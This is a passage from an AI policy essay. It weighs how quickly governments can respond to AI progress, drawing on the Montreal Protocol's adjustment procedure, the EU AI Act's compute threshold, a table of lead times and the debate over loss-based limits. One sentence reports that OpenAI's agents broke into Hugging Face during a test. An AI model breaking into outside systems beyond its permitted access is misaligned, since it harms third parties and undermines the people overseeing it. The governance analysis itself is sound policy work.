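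The time this gap gives institutions depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improved as fast as benchmark scores, it would trail them by only about 22 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the slower growth continues, the delay could become very long, but the data cover only four months at one company.

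Other events of 2026 fit the theory less well, because AI models affected outsiders long before they spread through the economy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or factory had adopted them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview changed computer security while only selected partners could use it. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that defenders such as Firefox's developers also benefited. They recommend this kind of resilience, but here it depended on a cautious company having the model first.

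The theory is weakest on automated research. An AI company can use its own model the day training finishes, with no customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy, even if adoption is slow elsewhere. Other limits might still slow AI research, such as the time experiments take or the poor judgment METR observed, and a doubling of research speed would fall far short of an intelligence explosion. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect years of warning before AI transforms jobs and hospitals, but much less reason to expect such warning before the next model arrives.

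### Agreements that can change quickly

The parties to a treaty do not have to repeat the whole process every time the facts change. The original Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. It also let the parties tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, by a vote if they could not reach consensus. The new limits would bind every party, including those that voted against them, without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still required a formal amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

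In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided to end the use of CFCs by 2000. This adjustment took effect in just over eight months, while an amendment they agreed at the same meeting, covering further chemicals, took 25 months. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the end date for CFCs from 2000 to 1996.

An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a limit on training compute as algorithms improved. But the procedure helps only once a treaty exists, and the Montreal Protocol took 69 months to agree and enter into force. It also helped that scientists could measure the ozone layer and that the chemical industry was developing substitutes. The United States and China seem very unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, and the MIRI draft gives both of them a veto.

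Governments can save more time by agreeing in advance what will happen when AI reaches a certain level. The EU AI Act does this in a mild form. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels.

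Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take an expert a month, or 160 working hours, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every 131 days. To have a limit in force by then, a government must start the process while AI is still weaker, and the table shows how much weaker it would be.

| Time for a limit to take effect | Horizon at which to start | The same, if AI progresses twice as fast |
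|---|---|---|
| 1 month, under a rule agreed in advance | 136 hours | 116 hours |
| 8 months, as for the London adjustment | 42 hours | 11 hours |
| 25 months, as for the London amendment | 2.7 hours | 3 minutes |
| 39 months, as for the EU AI Act | 17 minutes | 2 seconds |

A legislature that took 39 months to act would have to begin when AI could barely do 15 minutes' work, long before most voters saw a danger. If a rule were already in place, the legislature could wait to act until AI was close to the dangerous level and its effects were much easier to study. Inspectors would need to be similarly fast, given Gan's shrinking response window.

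Such a rule needs a good measure of capability. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also published his company's loss curve, but he thinks a limit on loss alone would have serious drawbacks.

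Loss covers only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into that stage, which brings alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica would track how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Both are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but outsiders would find them harder to check.

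Governments can also cancel a rule before it matters. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a level no known model had then reached. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Less than six months later, xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the order's threshold.
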